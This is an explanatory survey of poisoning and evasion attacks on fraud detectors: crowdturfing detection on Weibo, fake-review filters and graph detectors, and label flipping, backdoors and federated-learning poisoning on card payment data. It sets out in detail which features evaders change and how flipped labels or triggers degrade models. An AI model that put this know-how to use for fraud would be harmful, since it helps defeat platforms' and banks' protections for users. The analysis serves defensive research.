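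The attack is milder than injection because it doesn't make the training data contradict the accounts that the detector will later classify. The retrained detector learns from the workers' new behavior and can rely more heavily on whatever still distinguishes them from legitimate users. The detector would do no better than chance if a site could match all 35 features in every combination, but the published combinations fall well short of that.

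### What the changes would cost a site

A site can easily impose delays between tasks, and random delays make the timing of tweets less regular as well as less bursty. They would also slow the site down, and speed is part of what customers pay for. When Wang and colleagues posed as customers for their 2011 study of the job sites, more than 80% of the submissions for their Weibo and forum campaigns arrived within an hour.

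Workers sent few tweets by phone, partly because most phones could not handle the job sites' task and payment pages. A site could give its workers a phone app or a tool that disguises where a tweet came from. Either would cost money, and microblog work did not yet bring in much. By September 2011, customers had paid an average of about $12 per microblog campaign on ZhuBaJie, so the site's 20% fee would have earned it roughly $10,000 in total. But the number of campaigns was growing by 47% a month, so the investment might soon have looked more worthwhile.

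Profiles are harder to change because the jobs require certain features. Customers want accounts with an audience, and the researchers' own campaign for an iPhone dealer accepted only Weibo accounts with at least 3,000 followers. Interactions are even harder to change. Two thirds of worker accounts exchanged comments with at most one other person, and a site cannot make strangers interact with its workers.

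A crowdturfing site could reject the accounts that look least natural, but it would lose most of its workforce. Four in five worker accounts drew few comments, compared with about three in ten ordinary accounts. To match that proportion by rejection alone, a site would have to turn away about 71 of every 100 worker accounts, which would reduce the study's nearly 29,000 to about 8,300. Few people were behind these accounts to begin with. In 2011, the researchers offered 300 Weibo tasks on ZhuBaJie and limited each account to one. They received 204 submissions and concluded that the site had about 200 active Weibo workers.

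These judgements about cost were made before AI-written text became cheap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) includes an analysis by the firm Cyabra of newer fake accounts that post AI-written comments on journalists' and influencers' posts and form connections with real users. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) warns that bots driven by language models adapt their behaviour and make detectors with fixed features less accurate. The interaction features that protected the Weibo detector may now be much cheaper to imitate.

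Some buyers avoid the problem by hiring people who already use their accounts normally. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found five social media campaigns on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and notes that the accounts behave like human accounts because real people run them. The Weibo detector relied on workers logging on mainly to work, so it would probably struggle to detect someone who did one paid task among hundreds of ordinary posts.

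### What it is worth to know the detector

When a site first changes its rules, the platform's detector is still trained on the old behaviour, so the change works as an evasion attack until the platform retrains. The study's evasion tests suggest that evasion can be far more damaging than poisoning. Wang and colleagues trained the detectors on half of the accounts and let workers in the other half replace some of their features with the median for ordinary users. Imitating ordinary users makes paid work less efficient, so a worker wants to change as few features as possible.

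| What workers know besides the list of features | How they choose what to change | Workers who escape |
|---|---|---|
| The trained detector | Each worker finds the best set for one account | 20–50% with one feature, 99% with five |
| The trained detector | All workers use the best common set | 99% with 15 features |
| Which features best separate the classes | All workers start with the most informative | Close to the best common set against the trees, fewer against the SVMs |
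| How ordinary users behave | Each worker starts where the account is least typical | Up to 98% with 15 features |
| Nothing more | At random | Under 40% with 15 features |

The five-feature result is a worst case for the detector. One to five features can be chosen from the 35 in 384,167 ways, and the researchers searched for the best choice by running the detector on each altered account. A real worker could learn about the detector only by seeing which accounts Weibo banned. Wang and colleagues estimate that reconstructing the detector this way would take millions of specially prepared profiles.

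Workers who know only how ordinary users behave need some way to judge which of their features stand out. The researchers tried two. One divides the gap between the worker's value and the normal median by the full range of normal values. The other uses the worker's percentile among ordinary users and is calculated as

|percentile − 50| / 100.

Suppose ordinary users have a median of 300 followers and the most popular has a million. A worker with 5,000 followers scores only about 0.005 on the first measure, because the range is so wide. If 95% of ordinary users have fewer followers than that, the worker scores 0.45 on the second measure, which reflects how unusual the account is. The trees were much easier to evade with the second measure, probably because a tree only checks whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so an account's rank matters more than the size of the gap.

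Finding out what is normal takes little effort. A random sample of 0.1% of active accounts, about 370 profiles, was enough to estimate the medians accurately. Even estimates off by as much as 25 percentiles only slightly changed the number of workers who escaped detection.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers with realistic knowledge are much less effective. Their tests support this if effectiveness is measured by how many features a worker has to change, but they don't show that such workers will be caught. Against the polynomial SVM, workers who changed 15 features by percentile escaped detection 98% of the time, almost as often as those who used the best common set. Because the percentile group didn't know the detector, they changed about ten more features than the individual optimum required.

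The strength of that deterrent depends on which features workers have to change, and the study treats all 35 as independent and equally hard to change. But the shares of tweets sent from the five kinds of client must add up to 100%, so nobody can change just one. A worker may also be unable to give up followers that customers insist on. Real workers would therefore probably find evasion harder than the percentages suggest.

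The best classifier also depended on what the attacker knew. The SVMs were more robust against workers who knew which features were most informative, and the trees against workers who compared themselves with ordinary users. Detectors trained only on professional workers were easier to evade than those trained on everyone. They were trained to detect strong signs of paid work, so workers could evade them by behaving slightly more normally.

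Workers may not evade detection this way for long. If the site's records still identify them, the platform can retrain its detector on their new behaviour, and many accounts that exactly match the medians for normal users would be easy to recognise.

### Hiding the records

A site can try to prevent this by hiding its records, as ZhuBaJie had begun to do. Wang and colleagues expected secrecy to make recruiting harder, because their 2011 study had found that crowdturfing arranged in private attracted few people. In that study, they found 14 chat groups on the messaging network QQ, with about 2,000 users in total. Each group averaged only 28 messages a day, mostly idle chat.

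Later evidence makes secrecy look like less of a handicap. *Sentiment Analysis for Troll Detection on Weibo* describes a network discovered in 2013 that had about 20,000 paid posters in 50 chat groups. Sellers have also found ways to advertise without publishing a list of accounts. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 68 Telegram channels that sold likes, follows and comments, and found that 39 of them posted images of past results, such as higher follower counts, as proof that the service worked.

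A platform can still collect labels cheaply by posing as a customer. The nine short campaigns that Wang and colleagues ran in 2011 had budgets of $15 each and drew 894 submissions, or about 15 cents per submission. Workers kept submitting after a campaign was full in case the customer rejected earlier entries. At that price, 14,000 submissions, one for each account in the study's turfing class, would cost about $2,100. They would come from fewer than 14,000 accounts, though, because the same few workers would keep returning. Short campaigns mostly attract full-time workers who control many accounts. These workers are the most useful to catch, but a detector trained only on them would be easier to evade.

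Buying fake engagement to identify the accounts that deliver it still works and has become cheaper. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €252 on fake engagement across seven platforms and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, at less than one cent per account. Most were bots, which are cheaper than people. Five weeks after the purchases, the platforms had removed, on average, about half of these accounts.

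A platform can also join a site as a worker and see which posts customers want promoted. Song, Lee and Kim (2015), in *CrowdTarget*, registered at nine crowdturfing sites and collected 19,398 tweets for which customers wanted retweets. They trained a detector to recognise the promoted tweets rather than the workers' accounts, because the accounts looked normal. Paid retweets arrived at a steady pace, whereas ordinary ones peaked soon after the tweet was posted. Paid retweets also came mostly through a single application and from accounts that did not follow the author. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 96% of the promoted tweets, including some bought from bot sellers.

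Individual workers have little influence over this pattern because it depends on what hundreds of others do. Song and colleagues argue that sites would also struggle to change it because, for example, workers choose their own hours, and following every customer would make their accounts less attractive. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not alter the features to test these arguments. All the ordinary tweets in their data came from verified accounts with at least 100,000 followers, so the detector might raise more false alarms about people with smaller audiences.

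## Poisoning detectors of fake reviews

Crowdturfing sites also sell reviews, but fake-review detectors rarely get their labels from those sites' records. Most labels come from the review platform's own filter, so an outsider can't simply add names to a list. An attacker has to post reviews and rely on the filter to mislabel them.

### Sources of review labels

Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, combined five collections of Yelp restaurant reviews. They labelled reviews fake if Yelp's filter had hidden them (249,612) and real if Yelp displayed them (1,831,377). Yelp acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. If it missed one fake for every one it caught, and hid no honest reviews, about 14% of the reviews labelled real would be fake.

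A platform can also buy fake reviews, which costs more but makes the labels more certain. Yao and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $1 to $10 for a Yelp review, and found an average price of $19.60 in 20 forum posts. At those prices, 1,000 examples would cost between $1,000 and nearly $20,000. A seller who recognised the platform as the buyer could deliver reviews unlike those sold to other customers, and the detector would learn the wrong signs. Commissioned fakes can be misleading even without sabotage. Detectors recognise fakes that researchers commissioned from crowd workers much more easily than those Yelp's filter hides, partly because the hired writers' word choice differed noticeably from that of genuine reviewers.

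Asking people to label reviews by reading them no longer works well. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that people distinguished real product reviews from machine-written ones with only 50.8% accuracy, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at judging fake negative ones, while language models tended to classify most reviews as real. Labels from either source would mark many fake reviews as real.

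Researchers can instead generate the fakes themselves. An outsider cannot falsify the labels on these fakes, because the researchers know which reviews they generated. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues had three language models each write about 2,500 positive reviews of poorly rated products. They added these to 86,758 Amazon reviews to simulate fraudsters posting from hijacked accounts. *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs* gave a language model extra facts to make its fake reviews more realistic, then trained a detector on those reviews.

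The labels in the honest group are less reliable, because Liu and colleagues counted every original Amazon review as genuine. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on e-commerce platforms was probably fake. At that rate, the honest group would contain about 8,700 fakes, more than three times the number of reviews labelled as fake.

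FraudSquad, Liu and colleagues' detector, learned from labels on only 1% of the reviews, or about 890. Roughly 25 of these were fake, so adding five false labels to the fakes would make a sixth of that group wrong. With clean labels, the detector caught 96–99% of the machine-written reviews, and about nine in ten of the reviews it flagged were fake. On 5,854 Yelp hotel reviews labelled by Yelp's filter, it caught only 38% of the fakes, and a third of its flags were correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter's complicated rules make its labels hard to learn. Having only about 59 labelled Yelp reviews probably also hurt, although the detector did well on a Chinese dataset with about 130.

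### How missed fakes become honest examples

The filter's mistakes can grow when a platform retrains its detector on the filter's own decisions. Fraudsters can then poison the detector without knowing how it works, and perhaps without meaning to. Suppose they start posting 1,000 fake reviews of a new kind each month, and the filter catches 100. The other 900 stay on the site and enter the next training set labelled honest, alongside the 100 labelled fake. A detector that follows the majority label learns to pass all reviews of this kind, and the following month it catches none.

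More generally, let *N* be the number of fakes of one kind, *c* the share that the filter catches, and *H* the number of honest reviews that look much the same. The fake label is in the majority only if *cN* is greater than (1 − *c*)*N* + *H*, which means that

*c* > ½ + *H*/(2*N*).

With 1,000 fakes and 500 similar honest reviews, retraining makes the detector better at catching this kind of fake only if the filter catches more than 75% of the fakes. If the filter catches less than that, retraining makes the detector worse at catching them. A bigger campaign lowers the required share, but never below half.

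Real detectors need not follow the majority so strictly, and a platform can give extra weight to the fakes it has found. It can also correct labels with evidence from outside the filter, such as complaints or fake reviews it has bought. The loop is most dangerous when all the labels come from the filter.

The closest experiment concerns fake news. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) considers a detector that keeps learning from new articles. The attacker wants it to misclassify one particular article but cannot edit that article, so the attacker adds other items to the training data. In the first tests, on logistic regression models, the damage depended on the model's complexity and the type of attack.

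### Reviews written by a neural network

Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether software could replace paid reviewers. They trained a recurrent neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews to predict text one character at a time. A second program replaced food words with ones that suited the restaurant. Hired writers tend to post in bursts, which detectors flag, but software can spread its reviews over time.

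The researchers first tried a linear SVM with 77 features of wording and style, trained on Yelp's hidden and displayed reviews. When the network generated its most varied text, the SVM caught 58% of the machine-written reviews, but fewer than one in five of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. If 12% of the test reviews were machine-written, as in the full dataset, the SVM must have flagged about 35% of the honest ones, more than any platform could hide. A stricter version would flag fewer honest reviews but would probably catch less than half of the fakes, too few to stop the loop described above.

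Yao and colleagues then collected 600 surveys from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them machine-written. At the generator setting that fooled them most, the workers marked only 16% of the machine-written reviews as fake, and 41% of the reviews they marked were machine-written. Guessing would have been correct about 12.5% of the time, so the workers had some ability to spot fakes. But if their answers had been used as training labels, 84% of the machine-written reviews would have been labeled honest, and most of the reviews labeled fake would have been real. In a second round of 400 surveys, workers rated the machine-written reviews they had missed at 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for real ones.

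The defence that Yao and colleagues proposed uses two neural networks, one trained on known machine-written reviews and the other on real ones. Each network estimates how probable every character of a new review is, given the characters before it. The platform flags the review if the average of

log(*P*_F / *P*_L)

is above zero, where *P*_F is the estimate of the network trained on fakes and *P*_L that of the network trained on real reviews. The method exploits the limited size of the attacker's network, which cannot store everything about how people string characters together. With 120,000 training reviews of each kind, the defence caught more than 97% of the machine-written reviews, and more than 98% of its flags were correct. With 1,000 of each kind, its F-score, which combines those two measures, was 0.80 out of a possible 1.

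Yao and colleagues also argued that evading the defence would take a lot of computation. Doubling the size of their largest main network reduced detection by only 2.7% and made training take more than five times as long. That argument is much weaker now, because fraudsters can download large models that someone else has trained. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) generated fake reviews with one such model, GPT-2, an early public language model. When they asked 80 volunteers to find the real review among four, the answers were close to random, and three automatic detectors also made many mistakes. They used their fakes only as test inputs, as Yao and colleagues did in their attack.

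Neither study corrupted a detector's labels, but the two-network defence should tolerate some corruption. Suppose that a share π of the supposedly real training reviews are machine-written. A network that learned this mixture perfectly would give a review *x* the probability

π*P*_F(*x*) + (1 − π)*P*_L(*x*),

where *P*_F(*x*) and *P*_L(*x*) are now the probabilities of the whole review under clean training. As long as π is below 1, this is smaller than *P*_F(*x*) exactly when *P*_L(*x*) is, so no decision changes. The defence is steadier than a classifier that follows the majority because it learns each group separately. Its margin for error does shrink, however. If π is 10%, no review can be more than ten times as probable under the fake model as under the honest one. Imperfect networks could easily make errors of that size over several hundred characters.

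### Does poisoning need much coordination?

In their introduction, Yao and colleagues write that poisoning and targeted evasion "have limited impact, and require significant coordination across workers". They did not test poisoning themselves but cite the 2014 Weibo study, from the same research group. That study, however, called its detectors highly vulnerable to attack and described poisoning by the operators of job sites as powerful.

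The remark fits the attacks in which a site changes how its workers behave, but not the false entries in the job sites' records. Changing workers' behavior needs coordination, and it barely affected the Weibo detectors. The false entries did far more damage and needed only one operator.

A review platform that takes its labels from its own filter is safer than the Weibo detector from falsified job-site records, because it doesn't use them. But attackers' need to coordinate protects detectors much less than it did in 2014, because one program can now write thousands of reviews and decide when to post them. Yao and colleagues set out to demonstrate this threat. Their reassurance about poisoning is therefore weakest for machine-written reviews.

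The likely damage also differs. Fake reviews that pass a filter enter the honest group, so training on them mostly makes the detector miss more fakes, whereas a job site's false entries made the Weibo detector flag honest users. Honest reviews heavily outnumber the fakes in that group, as honest payments do unnoticed card frauds, since the Yelp data contain about seven displayed reviews for every hidden one.

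### Detectors that miss new kinds of fakes

Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stay On-Topic* how quickly a review detector's labels can become outdated. They adapted a translation program to turn a restaurant's name, location and rating into a review. They then trained two detectors on older kinds of fakes. They trained one on 5,000 human reviews and 5,000 from their copy of Yao and colleagues' generator, and the other on 100,000 hidden and 100,000 displayed Yelp reviews.

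Neither detector could separate 1,000 of the new fakes from genuine reviews. The second detector gave the new fakes scores closer to those of displayed reviews than hidden ones. Yet a detector trained on examples of the new fakes reached an F-score of 97%. The new fakes had recognisable features, such as how often they used certain pronouns and punctuation, but the first two detectors had not learned these features from the older labels.

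Outdated labels can thus do some of the same harm as corrupted ones, even if every label was correct when the platform collected it. They can also start the retraining loop described above. If a fraudster switches to a new generator, a detector that was not trained on that generator's reviews passes most of them.

Correct new labels would stop the loop, but someone has to recognise the first fakes. Juuti and colleagues tested 20 people with computer science training, who knew that each set of 30 reviews contained four fakes. The participants found 61% of the fakes from the older generator but only 20% of those from the new one. Random guessing would have found 13%.

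The 97% result also depends on Juuti and colleagues' assumption that all 2.9 million public Yelp restaurant reviews in their data were genuine. They made this assumption, which was reasonable at the time, because by September 2017 nobody had reported machine-written reviews on a large scale. A platform that assumed the same about recent reviews would probably label many machine-written ones as honest.

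Language models have made it harder to keep examples up to date. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) argues that new models appear too fast for anyone to collect sample reviews from each. It therefore tests its detector on 1,000 fake reviews from Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose text was not in the training data. Gemini wrote them by continuing the openings of real reviews. These fakes, too, were used only for testing. Liu and colleagues trained and tested FraudSquad on fakes from the same language model each time, so its high scores do not show how well it would detect fakes from a new one.

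### Attacks on graph-based detectors

Many recent detectors arrange reviews in a graph. They usually link two reviews if the same person wrote both, or if both are about the same product and have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. A graph neural network then scores each review partly by the features of the reviews linked to it. This can expose accounts that work together, but it also lets a fraudster change one review's score by posting others.

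Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested an attack on fake-review detectors using 45,900 Yelp reviews. They grouped known fakes into gangs and built a program, MonTi, that designs extra reviews to make a gang's fakes look honest. For most gangs, the extra reviews numbered at most about 5% of the gang's reviews and their direct neighbours in the review graph. The attacker knew the graph and some of the labels, and planned the attack on a surrogate model. The detectors had already finished training, so this was an evasion attack.

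The table shows the share of the gangs' fakes that three fraud detectors passed as honest.

| Detector | No attack | Surrogate: a general-purpose graph network | Surrogate: the same type of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 55.6% | 31.9% |
| PC-GNN | 59.1% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| GAGA | 28.0% | 29.6% | 37.7% |

Knowing the type of detector helped the attack only against GAGA. Against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the attack worked better when Choi and colleagues planned it on the simpler network. Both detectors select which neighbours to use, which may make it harder to calculate the effect of an added review.

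Real fraudsters would have less freedom than MonTi, which chose the features and links of each added review directly. A fraudster has to write a review whose text produces the right features, and cannot choose its links one by one, because each review is linked to every other review of the same product from the same month.

Choi and colleagues did not retrain the detectors after the attack. On a real platform, the fakes that passed would stay on the site and could enter the next training set as honest reviews, along with the extra reviews that had protected them. Choi and colleagues left out several graph detectors because they cannot score reviews added after training. A platform using one of these would have to retrain it to cover new reviews, which would put the attacker's reviews in the training graph even sooner. FraudSquad also uses the known labels of neighbouring reviews as an input,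 so a false label could affect the scores of linked reviews directly, as well as through what the detector learns.

### Poisoning studies on related systems

No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have altered the training data of a review-fraud detector, either to poison the detector or to plant a backdoor. Researchers have poisoned several related systems, however.

Recommender systems, which suggest products to customers, are a common target of poisoning. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that generates fake user profiles and adds them to a recommender's training data. It assumes that the attacker can see only part of the genuine data. Recommenders are easier to poison this way than fraud detectors because they learn directly from users' ratings, while a fake review must be mislabeled before it can mislead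 a detector in the same way.

*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) simulates fraudsters whose fake reviews corrupt a graph of Amazon products. The training data included the corrupted graph, but the model classified products, so the experiment does not measure how many fake reviews a poisoned detector would miss.

Other work alters the labels used to train a graph neural network. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who choose which labels to flip to do the most damage, and notes that few such defences exist. Its tests use general benchmarks, including a graph of Amazon products, but no fraud data. An outsider on a review site could not choose labels so freely.

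*Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) surveys backdoor attacks on graph networks in which the planted pattern is a small group of nodes and links. Patterns based on weakly informative features are hard to notice because they barely affect how the model treats ordinary records. In a review detector that learned from its own filter, reviews carrying the pattern would first have to pass that filter.

Better writing alone may not get a fake review past a filter that also uses behaviour. *TH-GNN* (2026), which detects fake profiles that language-model agents create in recommender systems, argues that links and timing remain informative even when the text looks genuine. Liu and colleagues found that FraudSquad performed better with the review graph than with text alone. Labels based on behaviour as well as text should therefore be harder to corrupt, although fraudsters who control many accounts can also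 change when and where they post.

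## Flipped labels and hidden triggers in credit card data

Fraudsters who want to mislead a review filter have to post reviews and hope that the filter mislabels them. In experiments on card payments, researchers usually download a public dataset, change some of the labels themselves, and measure how much worse the detector gets. These tests show how much false data a detector can tolerate, but a real attacker would first need a way to change those labels.

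### The payments of September 2013

Most of these experiments use the same dataset, which Dal Pozzolo and others made at the machine learning group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. According to *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days. Of these, 492 (0.17%) are frauds. To protect the cardholders' privacy, the dataset's makers applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them. The 28 resulting features are named only V1 to V28. Only the time and the amount kept their meaning.

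This anonymity limits what a poisoning test can show. A researcher can set V14 to any value but can't tell what kind of purchase would produce it, or whether any purchase would. The data also have no card numbers, so nobody can add a false payment and recalculate that customer's averages. And the data cover only two days, which is too short to follow a detector through weeks of retraining.

The data also contains few frauds. Researchers commonly train on 80% of the data and test on the rest, which leaves about 394 frauds for training and 98 for testing. Each fraud a detector misses in the test therefore lowers its recall, the share of frauds caught, by about one percentage point.

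### Three attacks on three models

*A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks* (Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of poisoning attacks on these data. The researchers poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training records and 15% of the legitimate ones. They tested random label flipping, strategic label flipping (in which the attacker selects the records) and a backdoor.

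They used a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost. All three combine many small models, but AdaBoost and XGBoost build theirs in sequence, and each new model concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. That makes them more likely to fit false labels, because a mislabelled record keeps being counted as an error.

Fashoto and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alerts that are real frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that trigger an alert. A bank can usually catch more frauds by lowering the score at which a payment triggers an alert, but this also produces more false alarms. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

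The random forest scored highest, with an AUPRC of 0.89 under the backdoor attack. AdaBoost scored lowest, with 0.62 under strategic flipping, which Fashoto and colleagues judged the most damaging of the three attacks. These two results differ in both the model and the attack, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of either one. Measuring the damage from an attack requires subtracting a model's score under attack from the same model's score on clean data.

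### What flipping 15% of the labels does

With an 80% training set, 15% of the legitimate records is about 34,100 payments. Relabelling these as fraud, and 5% of the frauds as legitimate, leaves about 34,100 legitimate payments and 374 real frauds in the fraud class, so only about one in 92 records labelled as fraud is correct.

Random flipping can still do surprisingly little harm. Suppose that payments with certain features have a true probability *p* of being fraudulent. After the flipping, the probability that such a payment carries a fraud label is

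0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.8*p*.

The probability of a fraud label rises with *p*, so a detector that learned these probabilities perfectly would rank all payments in the same order as before, and its AUPRC would not change. If it flagged every payment whose label was more likely than not to be fraud, it would flag those with *p* above 0.44, compared with 0.5 on clean data.

Random false labels do the most harm to models that base each prediction on very few records, as the Weibo tests suggested. A single decision tree that splits until every leaf holds one record would copy the false labels and flag roughly 15% of ordinary payments, or about 8,500 false alarms in a test set with 98 frauds.

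Strategic flipping can be much worse because it can concentrate the false labels in one group. For example, an attacker might relabel as fraud an entire, easily recognised group that makes up 15% of the legitimate payments. The detector would learn that this group is always fraudulent and rank it above the real frauds, 5% of which are now labelled legitimate. Even if the detector ranked everything else correctly, its AUPRC on the test set would be about 0.006.

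The same detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.69 on a test set with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments. It would treat each payment exactly as before, but a much larger share of its alerts would be frauds. Random guessing would give 0.5 on the balanced set and 0.0017 on the natural one. AdaBoost's 0.62 would therefore be fairly good at the natural fraud rate but poor on balanced data.

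### Balancing before or after the attack

Fashoto and colleagues balanced the two classes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic frauds by mixing the features of neighbouring real ones. The order of the steps matters a great deal, but their published description fits either order.

If the classes are balanced before the labels are flipped, the training set has about 227,500 records in each class. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels and 15% of the legitimate ones then leaves about 250,200 records labelled as fraud, of which only 14% are legitimate payments.

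If the labels are flipped before SMOTE runs, 99% of the records it treats as fraud are mislabeled. SMOTE then creates nearly 159,000 more "frauds", almost all of them mixtures of honest payments. Among training records that look like ordinary payments, the share labeled as fraud rises from 15% to just under half. Giving the fraud class extra weight, another common remedy for imbalance, would also amplify the false labels.

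### Looking for a tipping point

In *Understanding the Impact of Data Poisoning on Financial Fraud Detection*, Hong and Bhandari (2025) ask whether there is a "pollution threshold", a share of poisoned data beyond which performance drops sharply. They presented plans at Arkansas Tech University to test label flipping and altered features on a public card dataset. The abstract mentions expected findings but gives no threshold.

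Judging by simple arithmetic, the answer seems to depend on balancing. The table assumes that the training set contains 80% of the data, and that the attacker relabels random legitimate payments as fraud but doesn't change the labels of the 394 frauds. The last two columns show the share of ordinary-looking training records labeled as fraud.

| Legitimate records flipped | False frauds | Balancing first, or none | Balancing after flipping |
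|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 45 | 0.02% | 9% |
| 0.17% | 394 | 0.17% | 33% |
| 1% | 2,275 | 1% | 46% |
| 15% | 34,118 | 15% | Just under 50% |

When balancing is the last step, the first few hundred false labels do most of the harm, and the next 30,000 add little. The detector does not suddenly collapse at a high share of poison, so a search that began at 5% could miss the range where most of the harm occurs. Without balancing, most ordinary payments are still labeled legitimate until the attacker has flipped half of them.

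Hong and Bhandari planned to use three models that should also respond differently: logistic regression, a random forest and an isolation forest. The isolation forest flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, normally without using labels. Flipping labels would leave its training unchanged, but a bank that used the flipped labels to set the alert level could still set it wrongly.

They also ask which features are most sensitive to poisoning. They can rank V14 against V12, but because the data is anonymised, a bank couldn't tell from the ranking which detail of a payment to watch.

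### Why a backdoor needs a different test

A backdoor barely changes how a detector treats ordinary payments, so the detector's AUPRC on them should be high whether the backdoor failed or worked perfectly. The random forest's AUPRC of 0.89 is evidence of resistance only if the frauds in the test carried the pattern. Khan and Abusager therefore reported an attack success rate for their backdoors alongside the usual measures. On card data, this rate would be the share of frauds carrying the pattern that the detector classifies as legitimate.

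*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on records of network traffic. Both use labelled examples when they make a prediction instead of training on them beforehand. Relabelling attacks as harmless barely affected accuracy until 20% of the examples were poisoned. TabICL's accuracy then fell to 88%, while TabPFN-2.5's stayed at 99%.

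With only 10 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the backdoor made TabPFN-2.5 let through 96% of the attacks that carried the pattern and TabICL more than 99%. Accuracy on other traffic changed little. However, the pattern used values far outside the normal range, and a bank might filter out such records. Nassiri and colleagues also cite work in which Pleiter and others planted strong backdoors in XGBoost, one of the models in the card comparison.

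Backdoor tests on the public card data have a further weakness, because a fraudster may be unable to make a payment that carries a pattern in the anonymous features. A payer can choose the amount but not the value of a feature such as V14.

### Who could change the labels

Insiders are the most obvious suspects for flipping labels in bulk. In WatersTechnology's *Data Poisoning*, Gary Yiu, head of IT audit at Bank of China (Hong Kong), argues that banks need to monitor the people who build their models. But the label changes in the card comparison would be hard to hide, since they would raise the apparent fraud rate from 0.17% to about 15%. Flipping 394 legitimate records would only double the number labelled as fraud, and might still do considerable damage if the bank then balanced its data.

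A company that supplies payment data could also falsify labels, or it could deliver only genuine records but choose which ones to include. Nassiri and colleagues tested this kind of selection on their network data. They used genuine, correctly labelled records that closely resembled the opposite class for up to 20% of the examples, and found no consistent loss of accuracy. A supplier probably has to falsify records or labels to do much harm.

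Customers create false fraud labels when they dispute payments they made themselves. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that some chargeback requests have nothing to do with fraud. The industry calls deliberate false disputes first-party fraud, and often uses the term for honest mistakes too. According to Mastercard's *First-party fraud*, 48% of consumers have disputed at least one charge they later recognised as legitimate. Others dispute charges to avoid paying. In one group covered by Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025), first-party fraud made up 21% of chargebacks.

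Those percentages are shares of people and of disputes, so they are much larger than the share of payments with false labels. If 21% of the 394 fraud labels in the training data were false, only 83 of nearly 228,000 payments would be mislabeled. To match the 15% in the card comparison, customers would have to dispute about one in seven legitimate payments.

False disputes can still accumulate at a single merchant. If a small merchant had 200 legitimate payments in the training data, 30 false disputes would label 15% of them as fraud. A detector that used the merchant as a feature might then block the merchant's honest customers. The public dataset has no merchant names, so it can't be used to test this.

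Most people who make false disputes want their money back and aren't trying to affect the detector, but they damage its training data as much as a deliberate attack would. The Paypers reports that firms commonly put first-party fraud and fraud by strangers in one category, which makes their models less accurate. Separate labels would help if firms can tell the two apart.

Mistakes in the opposite direction also occur without an attacker. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes fraudsters who try out many accounts and abandon the ones that don't work. These accounts look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify the label. Flipping 5% of the frauds in the card comparison changes only about 20 records, few enough to resemble this kind of everyday error.

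### A dishonest member in shared training

Federated learning lets several banks train one fraud detection model without exchanging customer records. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own payments and sends the changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns the new model. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, divided the public card data among ten simulated banks. The shared model caught 91% of frauds, while models the banks trained alone caught 68% on average.

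The arrangement also gives each member a way to poison everyone's detector. If the ten banks held equal shares of the training data, one that labelled all its legitimate payments as fraud would contribute about 22,700 false fraud labels, compared with 394 real frauds across the whole group. A member can also corrupt the update it sends without changing any labels. Panth and Nigam tried this with a single update in the tenth round of training, and the unprotected model never recovered.

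Panth and Nigam's defence attaches a mathematical tag to each update so that the server can detect tampering and malformed updates without reading any bank's update. They acknowledge that their system doesn't detect updates that are well formed but harmful. A dishonest bank that used flipped labels but otherwise followed the procedure exactly would compute a valid tag and pass the check.

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, tested a larger group of attackers on 12,000 synthetic records, about 30% of them in the class that stood for fraud. Five of the 20 members reversed their updates and doubled them. If all the honest members sent the same update *g*, the average would be

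(15*g* − 5 × 2*g*) / 20 = *g*/4,

and the model would still improve, at a quarter of the normal speed. Honest members with different customers send different updates, which partly cancel out, so the attack can do more harm than this. In Nayak's test, the F-score fell from 0.722 to 0.030. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 68%, close to the 70% or so that a program would get by never raising an alert.

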